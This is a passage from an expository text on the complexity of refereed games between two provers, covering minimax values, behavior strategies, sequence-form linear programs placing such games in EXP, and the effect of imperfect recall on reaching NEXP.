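Polynomial length removes both the undecidability and the repeated exponentials. A team's strategies then fit into tables of exponential size, which can serve as a certificate, and an exponential-time algorithm can check them against every play. Short team games therefore decide only problems in NEXP. They also reach all of NEXP through dependency quantified Boolean formulas, which *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) defines as formulas that list what each ∃-variable may depend on. For example,

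∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₁(x₁) ∃y₂(x₂) : φ

asks for a function that sets y₁ from x₁ alone and another that sets y₂ from x₂ alone, so that φ is always true. In game terms, one teammate sees x₁ and the other sees x₂. An ordinary quantified formula cannot express this directly, because whichever ∃-variable comes later may depend on everything before it. The 2001 paper proves that deciding these formulas is complete for NEXP.

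This conflicts with Reif and Peterson's 1981 claim, repeated in the 2002 paper by Peterson and colleagues, that polynomial memory is enough to judge any team game of polynomial length. Together with the completeness result, that claim would imply NEXP = PSPACE. The algorithm in the 1981 proof tries every team strategy, but the memory bound includes only the space needed to store a single play, not the strategy itself, which can be exponential. With a single yes-prover who has perfect recall, the algorithm doesn't need to store the whole strategy because it can choose each action as it reaches the corresponding record. With two separate views, or one player who forgets, it must give y₁ the same value for a given x₁ whatever x₂ is, and those cases lie in different branches of the search.

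## Judging by probability of winning: why the provers must randomize

If the yes-prover must be able to win with certainty, every game in which neither prover can force a win counts for the no-prover. A referee who judges by probability of winning can treat the two provers alike, but only if they may choose their answers at random. Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows why.

Each prover privately sends the referee one word, "heads" or "tails". The no-prover wins if the words match, and the yes-prover wins if they differ. This is the earlier guessing game with the yes-prover in place of the referee's coin. A yes-prover who always sends heads loses every play to a no-prover who also sends heads, and always sending tails fails in the same way. Each of the no-prover's pure strategies also loses every play to a yes-prover who sends the opposite word. So no pure strategy guarantees either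 prover any chance of winning.

If the yes-prover sends heads with probability p, it wins with probability 1 − p if the no-prover sends heads and p if the no-prover sends tails. It can guarantee the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2. By the same calculation, the no-prover can also guarantee a winning probability of 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2.

If the no-prover could read the yes-prover's word before answering, it would win every time, no matter how the yes-prover picked the word. Randomizing protects a prover only if its opponent must act without seeing the result.

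### The minimax theorem

Let M(i, j) be the probability that the referee accepts when the yes-prover plays pure strategy i and the no-prover plays pure strategy j. Let p and q be mixed strategies for the two provers. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max over p, min over j, of Σᵢ p(i) M(i, j) = min over q, max over i, of Σⱼ q(j) M(i, j)

The left side is the winning probability the yes-prover can guarantee, and the right side is the limit the no-prover can impose on it. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, explain the theorem as saying that a player loses nothing by going first and revealing its mixed strategy. The player reveals only the probabilities, not the strategy it draws. The opponent can then reply with a pure strategy, since no mixture of replies does better than the best reply in it.

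With pure strategies on both sides, the left side can be smaller than the right. In matching pennies they are 0 and 1.

In a refereed game, the winning probability the yes-prover can guarantee must equal the limit the no-prover can impose on it, because the prover who is right must be able to establish its case against any opponent. In a variant of matching pennies, the yes-prover wins when the coins differ, except that when it sends tails and the no-prover sends heads, the referee tosses a coin and the yes-prover wins half the time. With pure strategies, the yes-prover still guarantees only 0. The no-prover does best by always sending heads, which limits the yes-prover to 1/2. The fixed error margin requires the yes-prover to guarantee 2/3 or the no-prover to impose a limit of 1/3. Neither can, so the input has no verdict.

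The game has a value if the provers can use mixed strategies. If the yes-prover sends heads a third of the time, it wins with probability 1/3 whichever word the no-prover sends. If the no-prover sends heads two thirds of the time, the yes-prover wins with probability at most 1/3 whatever it does. The value is therefore 1/3, which counts as no.

The theorem guarantees that every input is either accepted or rejected under the exact threshold. It does not guarantee a fixed margin, so the designer of a game that needs one has to keep the value at least a fixed distance from the threshold on every input.

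### The trouble with pure strategies

Feigenbaum calls mixed strategies essential to the framework she developed with Koller and Shor. Earlier attempts to characterize complexity classes by games with hidden information used pure strategies. She describes those attempts as unsatisfactory and cites a 1995 paper she co-wrote for the discussion. Later work on pure strategies shows what a definition based on them would lose.

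If a referee answered yes exactly when the yes-prover had a pure strategy that won with at least some fixed probability, swapping the provers' roles would no longer turn a game for L into a game for the inputs outside L. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, found the same lack of symmetry in how hard it is to compute the best pure guarantee when the input lists the whole game tree, including any chance moves. The problem is NP-complete when the guarantee is for a team whose members see different things and whose opponent is fully informed. (NP is defined like NEXP, but with certificates of polynomial size and a polynomial-time check.) It is Σ₂P-complete, which most researchers believe is harder, when the guarantee is for the fully informed player against such a team.

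With pure strategies, the difficulty of finding the best strategy also depends heavily on whether the referee tosses coins. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen study games in which both players have perfect recall and there are no chance moves. Once the yes-prover fixes a pure strategy, a no-prover who knows that strategy can work out every position in advance, so hiding the position from it achieves nothing. An algorithm can therefore treat the no-prover as fully informed and find the yes-prover's best pure strategy in time proportional to the size of the game tree. With chance moves, this shortcut fails and the problem becomes NP-hard, which Hansen and colleagues credit to Blair and co-authors. Mixed strategies remove the dependence on the referee's coins, as the last part of this section shows.

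### Randomizing one answer at a time

A mixed strategy can be doubly exponential in size. A prover who receives one 20-bit question and answers with one bit has 2²⁰ information sets, so a pure strategy is a table with about a million entries. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible table, and the number of possible tables has more than 315,000 digits.

A prover can avoid that list by waiting for the question and then tossing coins to choose its answer. Game theorists call this a behavior strategy. It gives a probability for every possible answer at each information set. In the example, a million probabilities are enough.

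Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by taking this shortcut. As Li and colleagues state the theorem, every mixed strategy of a player has an equivalent behavior strategy if and only if the player has perfect recall. Two strategies are equivalent if, whatever the opponent does, each ending of the game is as likely under one as under the other.

To convert a mixed strategy into a behavior strategy, we keep, at each information set, only the pure strategies that agree with the answers the prover has already given on the way there. The probability of an answer is the fraction of the remaining weight on strategies that give it. For example, suppose a prover speaks twice, and its mixed strategy is to say "heads" both times or "tails" both times, with probability 1/2 each. Its behavior strategy tosses a fair coin to choose the first word and then repeats that word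 with certainty.

The prover must remember its first word to carry this out, because if it tossed a separate coin for each word, the words would differ in half of all plays.

Forgetting can also make local coin tosses better than any mixed strategy. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, a single player goes left or right three times without remembering whether it has moved before. It loses 2 points for three lefts, 1 for three rights and nothing otherwise. A pure strategy has to make the same move every time, so every mixture of pure strategies loses at least 1 point on average. A player who tosses a new coin before each move, going left with probability √2 − 1 (about 0.41), loses only about 0.34 on average.

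A prover with perfect recall can guarantee the same winning probability by drawing a complete strategy at random before play as by tossing coins during play, so the value of a refereed game is the same either way.

### Mixtures of few pure strategies

A prover can also keep a mixed strategy but shorten the list of pure strategies in it. Let c be the number of pure strategies available to the *opponent*, and let ε be the drop in winning probability that the prover is willing to accept. Lipton and Young prove that the prover can get within ε of the value by drawing uniformly from a suitable list of k pure strategies, repeats allowed, if

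k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

Althöfer proved the theorem independently in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994). The proof forms the list by drawing k pure strategies independently from the yes-prover's optimal mixed strategy, with k slightly above the bound. Against any one pure strategy of the no-prover, the list's winning probability is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation at least the value v. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is v − ε or less with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/c. The expected number of opposing pure strategies that hold the list to v − ε or less is therefore below 1. So there is at least one list that no opposing strategy holds to that level, and it guarantees a winning probability above v − ε.

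The argument shows that a good list exists without showing how to find it, but the provers have unlimited computing power.

The length of the list depends on how many options the opponent has, not on how many the prover has. If the opponent sends a single message of 1,000 bits and ε is 1/8, about 22,000 pure strategies are enough. If the opponent is the prover with the 20-bit question, the list needs about 23 million tables, which is still tiny compared with a number with 315,000 digits. In a game with many rounds, c is doubly exponential, so k is exponential. An exponential-time algorithm could write out the whole list, but a prover could not send it to a polynomial-time referee.

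Under the fixed margin, a yes-prover who could guarantee winning with probability 2/3 can lose 1/8 and still win with probability more than 1/2. But under the exact threshold, any loss may put a prover who can guarantee exactly 1/2 below the threshold.

### Letting the provers toss the referee's coins

If the provers randomize, they can supply the referee's coins too. Suppose the referee needs r random bits. Before the referee asks any questions, each prover privately sends it a string of r bits. The referee takes the exclusive-or of the two strings, which is 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ.

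If the yes-prover picks its bit by a fair coin toss, the exclusive-or is fair whatever the no-prover sent, because the no-prover's bit only determines whether the yes-prover's bit is kept or flipped. The yes-prover can therefore guarantee the original value v by sending uniform bits, ignoring them from then on, and playing its best strategy from the original game. The no-prover can hold the yes-prover to v in the same way, so the new game also has value v, although its referee tosses no coins.

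A prover who sends predictable bits lets its opponent work out the referee's coins. This can only weaken the predictable prover's position, so the referee does not need to check that either prover's bits are random.

In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues apply this method to proofs in which a prover sends one message and the verifier then tosses coins. In their game, one player chooses the message and one share of the coins, and the opponent chooses the other share.

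The method needs private channels, because a prover who saw the other's bits first could set the coins as it liked. It also needs the two shares to be independent. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* gives a reason to expect independence when the provers are opponents in a zero-sum game, because communicating directly cannot benefit both of them.

The referee must receive the shares before asking the first question that depends on them. A game with polynomially many rounds still has polynomially many after the extra turn, but a one-round game grows from two turns to three. In a one-turn game, the provers can send the shares with their messages, so this adds no turn.

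For one-turn games, Fortnow and colleagues' method also lets the provers stop randomizing. Each prover sends a list of k pure strategies, each consisting of a message and a share of the coins. The referee computes the verdict for all k² pairs and decides by majority. With ε = 1/8 and an original value of at least 2/3, the yes-prover has a list that wins at least 54% of the pairs against any list from the no-prover. If the original value is at most 1/3, the no-prover has a list that wins at least 54% of the pairs against any list from the yes-prover. So on every input, one prover has a pure strategy that is certain to win.

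The languages that such referees decide form the class S₂P, which lies inside Σ₂P. Every S₂P referee is also a one-turn referee with a fixed margin, so RG(1) equals S₂P. (*Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020) warns that Feige and Kilian use the name RG(1) for one-round games, which are RG(2) under the two-turn convention.)

*Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008) points out that the standard definition of S₂P lets one prover see the other's message. This is harmless because a winning list beats every possible reply. The list reveals a mixed strategy but no draw from it, and revealing a mixed strategy is safe by the minimax theorem. For games with many rounds, the lists would be exponentially long, so they can't be used to avoid the need for secrecy.

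Feigenbaum remarks that the referee needs no randomness in some interesting cases, but does not say which. The exclusive-or argument is consistent with this and more general, since it covers every private-channel game that allows the extra turn.

Combining shares from the two provers does not produce a fair coin in an open game where they take turns, because whoever sends its share second controls the coin. *Randomness for Free* (2010) finds the same contrast in games played on graphs. When both players see everything, deterministic rules can imitate chance moves if the players move at the same time, but not if they take turns. In the turn-taking games, the players also gain nothing by randomizing their own moves.

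Concealment works only if the referee or the provers randomize. If neither does, Hansen and colleagues' argument applies, and hiding positions from the no-prover doesn't change what the yes-prover can guarantee. Which of them randomizes matters much less. With polynomially many rounds and a fixed margin, a referee with private channels but no coins still decides exactly EXP, because the provers can supply the coins for Feige and Kilian's protocol. If the referee has secret coins but no private channels, turn-taking games remain at PSPACE.

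## Computing the value of the game in exponential time

The minimax theorem guarantees that every refereed game has a value but gives no practical way to find it. If both provers have perfect recall, an algorithm can find the value in exponential time, so RG lies inside EXP. The algorithm turns the game into a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

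Linear programs also solve ordinary matrix games, and *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) uses them to derive the minimax theorem. But the matrix for a refereed game would need a row for every pure strategy of the yes-prover and a column for every pure strategy of the no-prover, so it can be doubly exponential in size and take too long to write down. Even a prover who receives one 10-bit question and answers with one bit has 2¹⁰²⁴ pure strategies.

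The same prover has only 2,049 sequences of moves. There is one for each of the 2,048 question-answer pairs, plus the empty sequence, which describes the prover before it has answered. The algorithm works with these sequences instead of listing the pure strategies.

### From the referee's program to a tree

The algorithm first writes out every possible play as a tree. The referee can toss all its coins at the start and keep them secret, so the tree first branches over the coin strings. After that, the coins and the answers so far determine each question, so the tree branches only where a prover answers. When both provers answer in the same round, the yes-prover's answer can come first in the tree, because the no-prover does not see that answer.

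If the referee tosses r coins and the two provers' answers add up to a bits, the tree has at most 2^(r+a) endings. The algorithm runs the referee once for each ending to see who wins. Both r and a are polynomial in n, so the tree has at most exponential size. A method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree therefore takes at most exponential time in n. For example, cubing 2^(r+a) gives 2^(3(r+a)), which is still a single exponential.

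The algorithm then groups the positions into information sets. Two positions belong to the same set if the prover who must answer has received the same questions and given the same answers in both, so each prover has perfect recall.

### A claim that the no-prover can challenge

The next game is small enough to solve by hand. The referee tosses a fair coin that shows 0 or 1 and reveals it only to the yes-prover, who then claims or concedes. If the yes-prover concedes, it wins with probability 1/4. If it claims, the no-prover hears the claim and either accepts or challenges it. If the no-prover accepts, the yes-prover wins with probability 3/4. If the no-prover challenges, the yes-prover wins if and only if the coin shows 1, so a claim on coin 0 is a bluff.

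If the no-prover could see the coin too, it would challenge every claim on coin 0 and accept every claim on coin 1. The yes-prover would then do best to concede on 0, winning with probability 1/4, and claim on 1, winning with probability 3/4, so the value would be 1/2.

When the no-prover does not see the coin, the yes-prover's chances under pure strategies are as follows:

| Yes-prover's pure strategy | No-prover accepts claims | No-prover challenges claims |
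|---|---|---|
| Always claim | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Claim only on coin 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Claim only on coin 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Never claim | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a pure strategy, the yes-prover can guarantee itself only 1/2, and the no-prover can limit the yes-prover to 5/8 at best, by always challenging. The value of the game is therefore between 1/2 and 5/8.

### Realization weights

The realization weight of a sequence is the probability that the prover gives all the answers in it if asked the matching questions. Suppose a prover says "heads" with probability 0.6 in the first round and, if it did, says "heads" again with probability 0.5 in the second. The sequence "heads" then has weight 0.6, and "heads, heads" has weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

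Write x(σ) for the weight of the sequence σ. For an information set h, let σ_h be the sequence that brings the prover there, and let σ_h c be the same sequence followed by the answer c. The weights must satisfy

x(∅) = 1, x(σ) ≥ 0 for every σ, and Σ_c x(σ_h c) = x(σ_h) for every information set h

The last equation just splits the weight with which the prover arrives at h among the answers it can give there. In the claim-or-concede game, both of the yes-prover's information sets come directly after the empty sequence. Its weights for claiming and conceding therefore add up to 1 on coin 0, and again to 1 on coin 1. (The weights leave out the coin's own probability, so they don't form a single probability distribution.)

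These conditions describe the prover's strategies completely. A pure strategy satisfies them with weights of 0 and 1, and a mixed strategy averages the weights of pure ones, so it satisfies them as well. In the other direction, a prover can turn any weights that satisfy the conditions into a behavior strategy by giving the answer c at h with probability

x(σ_h c) / x(σ_h)

In the two-round example, dividing 0.3 by 0.6 recovers the probability 0.5. If x(σ_h) is 0, the prover never reaches h, so its answer there does not matter. Von Stengel points out that Kuhn's theorem follows from this conversion.

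Behavior strategies are about as short as lists of realization weights, but the algorithm needs the weights because a linear program cannot handle products of unknowns. The yes-prover's chance of winning contains products of its own behavior probabilities, such as 0.6 × 0.5. A realization weight treats each whole product as one unknown.

The referee's coins and verdicts go into a payoff matrix A with a row for each sequence of the yes-prover and a column for each sequence of the no-prover. To fill in an entry, the algorithm finds all endings to which that pair of sequences leads and adds up the probabilities of the coin strings on which the yes-prover wins. In the claim-or-concede game, the entries are:

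| Yes-prover's sequence | No-prover says nothing | Accept | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede on 0 | 1/8 | – | – |
| Claim on 0 | – | 3/8 | 0 |
| Concede on 1 | 1/8 | – | – |
| Claim on 1 | – | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The entry 1/8, for example, is the coin's probability of 1/2 times the 1/4 chance of winning after conceding. A dash means that the pair leads to no ending, and the matrix has a 0 there. If y(τ) is the no-prover's weight on its sequence τ, the yes-prover wins with probability

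Σ x(σ) A(σ, τ) y(τ), summed over all pairs of sequences

This expression is linear in x if y stays fixed, and linear in y if x stays fixed.

### Solving for both provers

Let c₀ and c₁ be the yes-prover's probabilities of claiming on coins 0 and 1, and let k₀ and k₁ be its probabilities of conceding. The unknown w stands for the part of its winning chance that comes from claims, after the no-prover has chosen the worse response for it. The yes-prover's linear program is to maximize

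(k₀ + k₁)/8 + w

subject to w ≤ 3(c₀ + c₁)/8, w ≤ c₁/2, c₀ + k₀ = 1, c₁ + k₁ = 1, and c₀, k₀, c₁, k₁ ≥ 0.

The first limit on w applies if the no-prover accepts and the second if it challenges. Moving probability from k₁ to c₁ lowers the first term by 1/8 per unit but raises both limits on w by at least 3/8 per unit, so the yes-prover should always claim on coin 1. The limits are then 3/8 + 3c₀/8 and 1/2. Bluffing more often raises only the first limit, which reaches 1/2 when c₀ = 1/3. Bluffing more than that lowers the first term by 1/8 per unit without allowing a larger w. The optimum is therefore c₀ = 1/3, and the yes-prover wins with probability (2/3)/8 + 1/2 = 7/12.

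At this bluffing rate, the yes-prover makes a quarter of its claims when the coin is 0. It therefore wins with probability 3/4 whether the no-prover challenges or accepts a claim, so neither reply is better for the no-prover.

The no-prover solves a matching program. Let it accept with probability p and challenge with probability 1 − p, and let u₀ and u₁ be the most that the yes-prover can gain from each coin, counting the coin's probability of 1/2. The no-prover minimizes u₀ + u₁ subject to

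- u₀ ≥ 1/8 and u₀ ≥ 3p/8, for conceding and claiming on coin 0
- u₁ ≥ 1/8 and u₁ ≥ 3p/8 + (1 − p)/2, for conceding and claiming on coin 1
- 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

Accepting more often lowers the last bound, which equals 1/2 − p/8. Up to p = 1/3, this does not raise u₀, because the yes-prover can already get 1/8 from coin 0 by conceding. Above 1/3, bluffing gives the yes-prover more than conceding does, and u₀ grows faster than u₁ falls. The no-prover should therefore accept a third of all claims, which gives u₀ = 1/8, u₁ = 11/24 and a total of 7/12.

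The value is therefore 7/12, and hiding the coin from the no-prover raises it by 1/12. One of the two strategies guarantees the yes-prover at least 7/12, and the other limits it to at most 7/12. Both bounds are easy to check against the tree, so nobody has to trust the program that found the strategies.

Every refereed game has such a pair of programs. Suppose the yes-prover fixes its weights x. The no-prover's best reply is then the solution of a linear program in y, which minimizes the yes-prover's chance of winning. Every linear program has a dual, a second program that exchanges maximum and minimum, and the two have the same optimal value if both have solutions that satisfy their constraints. The dual of the no-prover's program is a maximization, with one unknown for each of the no-prover's information sets and one for the start of the game. Its constraints remain linear when x becomes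 unknown again, so one program can maximize over both:

maximize v(∅) subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx

Here Ex = e collects the equations for the yes-prover's weights, Fy = f collects those for the no-prover's, and v contains the new unknowns. The unknown w in the small game is one of them. The dual of this larger program finds the no-prover's weights:

minimize u(∅) subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0 and Eᵀu ≥ Ay

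By duality the two optimal values are equal, which proves the minimax theorem again, this time without using pure strategies. Each prover has at most as many sequences as the tree has positions, so the linear programs grow only in proportion to the size of the tree.

### The route through exponentially many inequalities

*The complexity of two person zero sum games in extensive form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) gave an algorithm that finds an optimal behavior strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The algorithm was less direct than the pair of programs above. According to von Stengel, it used sequences for one player but pure strategies for the other. Its linear program therefore had few unknowns but one inequality for each pure strategy of the opponent, which would mean 2¹⁰²⁴ inequalities for the prover with the 10-bit question.

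The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the inequalities. It encloses the region that contains the solution in an ellipsoid and tests the center. If the center violates an inequality, the method cuts away the side that this inequality rules out, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats the test. Each step requires only one violated inequality. The course slides *Linear Programming III* use the term "separation oracle" for a subroutine that finds one or confirms that there is none.

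For a game, the subroutine computes the no-prover's best reply to the proposed weights by working backwards from the endings. For each possible answer at an information set, it adds up the yes-prover's chances of winning over all the positions in that set, then picks the answer with the smallest total. If the yes-prover would win less often against the resulting reply than the proposed solution requires, the inequality for that reply is violated. Otherwise, the inequalities for all the no-prover's pure strategies hold.

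This calculation depends on the no-prover's memory. If the no-prover has perfect recall, it has given the same earlier answers at every position in the set, so those answers do not affect the positions' relative likelihood. It can then choose its reply there without knowing what it will decide elsewhere. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos note in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* that the best reply can be computed in linear time in this case.

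*Linear Programming III* describes the ellipsoid method as a theoretical result and advises against implementing it. In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel described both players by sequences, which avoided exponentially many inequalities and let them use standard linear-programming software. Romanovskii had proved an equivalent result in 1962, but von Stengel reports that English-speaking researchers long overlooked it.

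The sequence form has since proved useful outside complexity theory. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, report that other researchers applied it to simplified versions of two-player Texas Hold'em with roughly ten million positions each. A refereed game can have more positions than that once its coins and answers total more than about 23 bits.

### What the exponential bound covers

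The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the linear program. For a refereed game, the matrix has exponentially many entries, and each is a multiple of 2⁻ʳ that can be written in about r bits. The program therefore has exponential length and can be solved in exponential time, which proves that RG is contained in EXP.

The optimal value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator can be written out in exponential time. The algorithm can therefore compare it with 1/2 however close they are, so the upper bound holds for the exact threshold as well as for the fixed error margin.

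The solution also contains optimal weights for both provers. The model allows the provers unlimited computing power, but either can compute an optimal strategy in exponential time.

Fortnow and colleagues recall that computing the exact value is EXP-hard even for a matrix game in which a Boolean circuit computes each entry. Since P differs from EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact value in general. Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP rules out a polynomial-time algorithm in the same way for games with a fixed margin and polynomially many rounds.

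### Pure strategies are harder to find

The linear program finds the best mixed strategy, but finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard when the referee tosses coins, even if both players have perfect recall. One of Li and colleagues' proofs uses a game much like claim-or-concede.

Suppose the referee draws a random edge of a graph and shows it only to the yes-prover, who names a vertex. The no-prover learns the vertex and guesses the edge. The yes-prover wins if the vertex is an endpoint of the edge and the guess is wrong.

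With a pure strategy, the yes-prover assigns one point to each edge. For each point the yes-prover uses, the no-prover can guess one of the edges assigned to that point. If the yes-prover uses k points, it loses on k edges, so its best pure strategy uses as few points as possible. These points must include at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

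In a triangle, the yes-prover needs two points to cover the three edges, so a pure strategy guarantees it only a 1/3 probability of winning. If it instead names a random end of the edge, the no-prover always has two equally likely edges to choose between, and the yes-prover wins half the time. No strategy can do better, because each point touches only two edges. Solving the linear program gives this value of 1/2 in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and the same method works for large graphs without finding a smallest cover.

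An optimal mixed strategy can contain foolish answers. In an example from Miltersen and Sørensen, a dealer shuffles a deck of cards. The first player can then end the game at no cost, or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. The first player should end the game, so the second player never has to answer. One program that uses the sequence form had the second player guess that the card is the ace, which is wrong 51 times in 52.

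That guess does not lower the amount the second player can guarantee, which is zero, so the strategy remains optimal, but it misses most of the gain from the opponent's mistake. This doesn't affect a proof that RG lies in EXP, but it would matter to someone who used the linear program to build a prover and expected it to exploit a weak opponent. Miltersen and Sørensen fix this in polynomial time by solving a slightly altered program in which every answer must have a tiny positive probability. The prover then has to prepare a sensible answer even to questions that would never come up in good play.

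### A prover who forgets

The equation Σ_c x(σ_h c) = x(σ_h) assumes that only one sequence leads the prover to each information set. If the prover forgets some of its own answers or the questions it has received, several sequences may lead to the same set. It must then give the answer c with the same probability after each of them. For two such sequences σ and σ′, the weights must satisfy

x(σc)/x(σ) = x(σ′c)/x(σ′)

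Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so the conditions are no longer linear.

The problem becomes much harder for any method, not just this one. Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a certain payoff is NP-hard in the size of the tree. A simple game based on a logical formula shows why. The formula has 100 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three different variables to have a particular truth value. The referee picks a clause at random and asks the yes-prover for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The yes-prover sees only the name of the current variable and forgets everything else. It wins if its answers satisfy the clause.

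The prover must give each variable a value without knowing which clause the question came from. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the prover can always win by using it. If not, every assignment fails to satisfy at least one clause, so the prover wins at most 99% of the time. Answering randomly doesn't improve on this, because it amounts to picking an assignment at random. Computing the prover's best chance of winning therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. The game tree has only 1,501 positions. The proof would fail for a prover with perfect recall, which could change its answer to suit the earlier questions.

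This proof needs the referee's coins, but Hansen and colleagues show that a single forgetful player is enough without them. Their player doesn't know how many moves it has made, and its own random choices select the clause.

Forgetting can also make the best probabilities irrational, as it did for the player who could not remember whether it had moved. This can happen even when a prover forgets less than that player did. Suppose the no-prover secretly chooses one of three tests. The referee then asks the yes-prover for a first word and a second word, each "heads" or "tails". The yes-prover wins the first test if both words are heads, the second if the first word is tails, and the third if the second word is tails. It knows which word the referee is asking for, but it has forgotten the first word by the time it chooses the second.

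If it says heads with probability p and then with probability q, its guaranteed winning chance is the smallest of pq, 1 − p and 1 − q. The best choice makes all three equal, so p = q and p² = 1 − p. This gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and a guaranteed winning chance of about 0.382. Since p is irrational, an algorithm cannot output the optimal probabilities exactly as fractions.

A prover who remembers its first word can do better by tossing one fair coin and saying the same word twice, which wins every test half the time. Against any fixed mixture of tests, either two heads or two tails wins at least half the time, so the no-prover cannot hold even the forgetful prover below 1/2. If the forgetful prover must toss separate coins for the two words, the most it can guarantee is therefore less than the lowest winning probability the no-prover can impose, and the game has no minimax value.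 Drawing a complete pure strategy before play would restore the value, but the prover would have to remember the draw.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues find that, in general, there is no limit to how much a player can gain by acquiring perfect recall. In the three-test game, perfect recall raises the prover's guarantee by a factor of about 1.3.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, explain the hardness by turning polynomials into games. Chance selects one term of the polynomial, and the player makes one decision for each factor in that term. All decisions about the same variable belong to one information set, so the player must use the same probability for each. If the payoffs contain the right coefficients, the expected payoff equals the polynomial. Finding a forgetful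 player's best strategy therefore means maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities between 0 and 1.

Gimbert and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single player can secure a positive payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, if the player may pass through the same information set twice. The problem is NP-complete if the player can never revisit an information set. With two players, even without such revisits, it is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which nobody has managed to place in NP, because the two sides may agree to a very large number of decimal places. This remains true if one player has perfect recall and the other forgets only its own actions.

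## How exact thresholds and the players' memory change the result

Forgetting makes a prover's best strategy harder to compute. A forgetful prover cannot adjust its answers to match what it said earlier, so the referee can catch contradictions that a prover with perfect recall would avoid. If the yes-prover forgets, refereed games can decide every problem in NEXP, which contains EXP and is probably larger.

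In 1995, Feigenbaum and colleagues studied these effects by varying what each prover sees and remembers. They also showed that games with perfect recall decide exactly EXP under the exact threshold. Even one message from each prover suffices, but the referee's verdict then depends on differences in winning probability that nobody could observe.

### The 1995 classification

Their model, the polynomially definable game system, is a refereed game of polynomial length whose rules set how much the referee tells each prover about the other's moves.

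The rules may also limit a prover's memory, so that it must answer later questions while remembering only some or none of the earlier rounds. Even a prover with limited memory randomly chooses a complete table of answers before play and follows it throughout, so every game still has a value.

Feigenbaum reports the results for both ways of counting a win. The class coNEXP in the table consists of problems whose inputs have certificates exactly when the answer is no, the reverse of NEXP.

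| What the provers see and remember | Exact threshold | Fixed error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both have perfect recall but do not see everything | EXP | EXP with polynomially many rounds, PSPACE with one round |
| Only the yes-prover forgets | NEXP | NEXP |
| Only the no-prover forgets | coNEXP | coNEXP |
| Both forget | Contains NEXP and coNEXP | Contains NEXP and coNEXP |

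The 1995 paper left open how a fixed margin affects games with perfect recall, and Feige and Kilian answered the question two years later.

### Why forgetting adds power

Suppose the yes-prover claims it can color the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. The referee names two points, one after the other, and asks for the color of each. It rejects if two joined points have the same color, or if it names the same point twice and gets two different colors.

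When four points are each joined to the other three, three colors are not enough, so the claim is false. A prover with perfect recall can still pass every test by repeating a point's color if the referee repeats the point, and otherwise picking a color it has not used yet.

A prover that has forgotten the first question cannot do this. Like the forgetful prover in the earlier formula game, it has to follow a fixed table, which here gives a color for each of the four points. At least two points share a color, so a referee that picks one of the six lines at random catches the prover with probability at least 1/6.

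The forgetful prover is like a team whose members agree on a plan and then answer one question each without hearing the others. Teammates could still use different tables of answers, so the referee sometimes asks both about the same point. A single prover who doesn't know which question came first has only one table, so the referee doesn't need this check.

The same test works for much larger graphs. A small circuit can describe a graph with 2ⁿ points by taking the names of any two points and computing whether a line joins them. Deciding whether a graph described this way has a valid 3-coloring is NEXP-complete. The coloring is exponentially long, but the referee only has to run the circuit on two names and compare two colors.

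This simple test needs the exact threshold. If the graph has no valid coloring, the prover's table may be wrong on only one line, and with 100-bit names the referee might find that line less than once in 10⁵⁰ plays. For a fixed margin, the referee must require the coloring in a redundant form, in which any flaw makes a constant fraction of the checks fail. Babai, Fortnow and Lund found such a form in 1991, for proofs by several cooperating provers who cannot talk to one another. Their referee uses only coins and needs no opposing prover.

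Feigenbaum lists as an open question whether a player who moves at random could replace one of the provers in games with hidden information without changing the class. But the referee could toss that player's coins itself, leaving a proof with one prover. If that prover is a forgetful yes-prover, the 1991 theorem gives all of NEXP. If it has perfect recall, the class falls to PSPACE, as is usual for single-prover proofs, so the replacement would preserve EXP only if PSPACE equals EXP.

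### Why the class stops at NEXP

If the no-prover has perfect recall, the class stays within NEXP, because the yes-prover's mixed strategy can serve as a certificate. The full strategy may be too long to write down, but a much shorter mixed strategy always does equally well.

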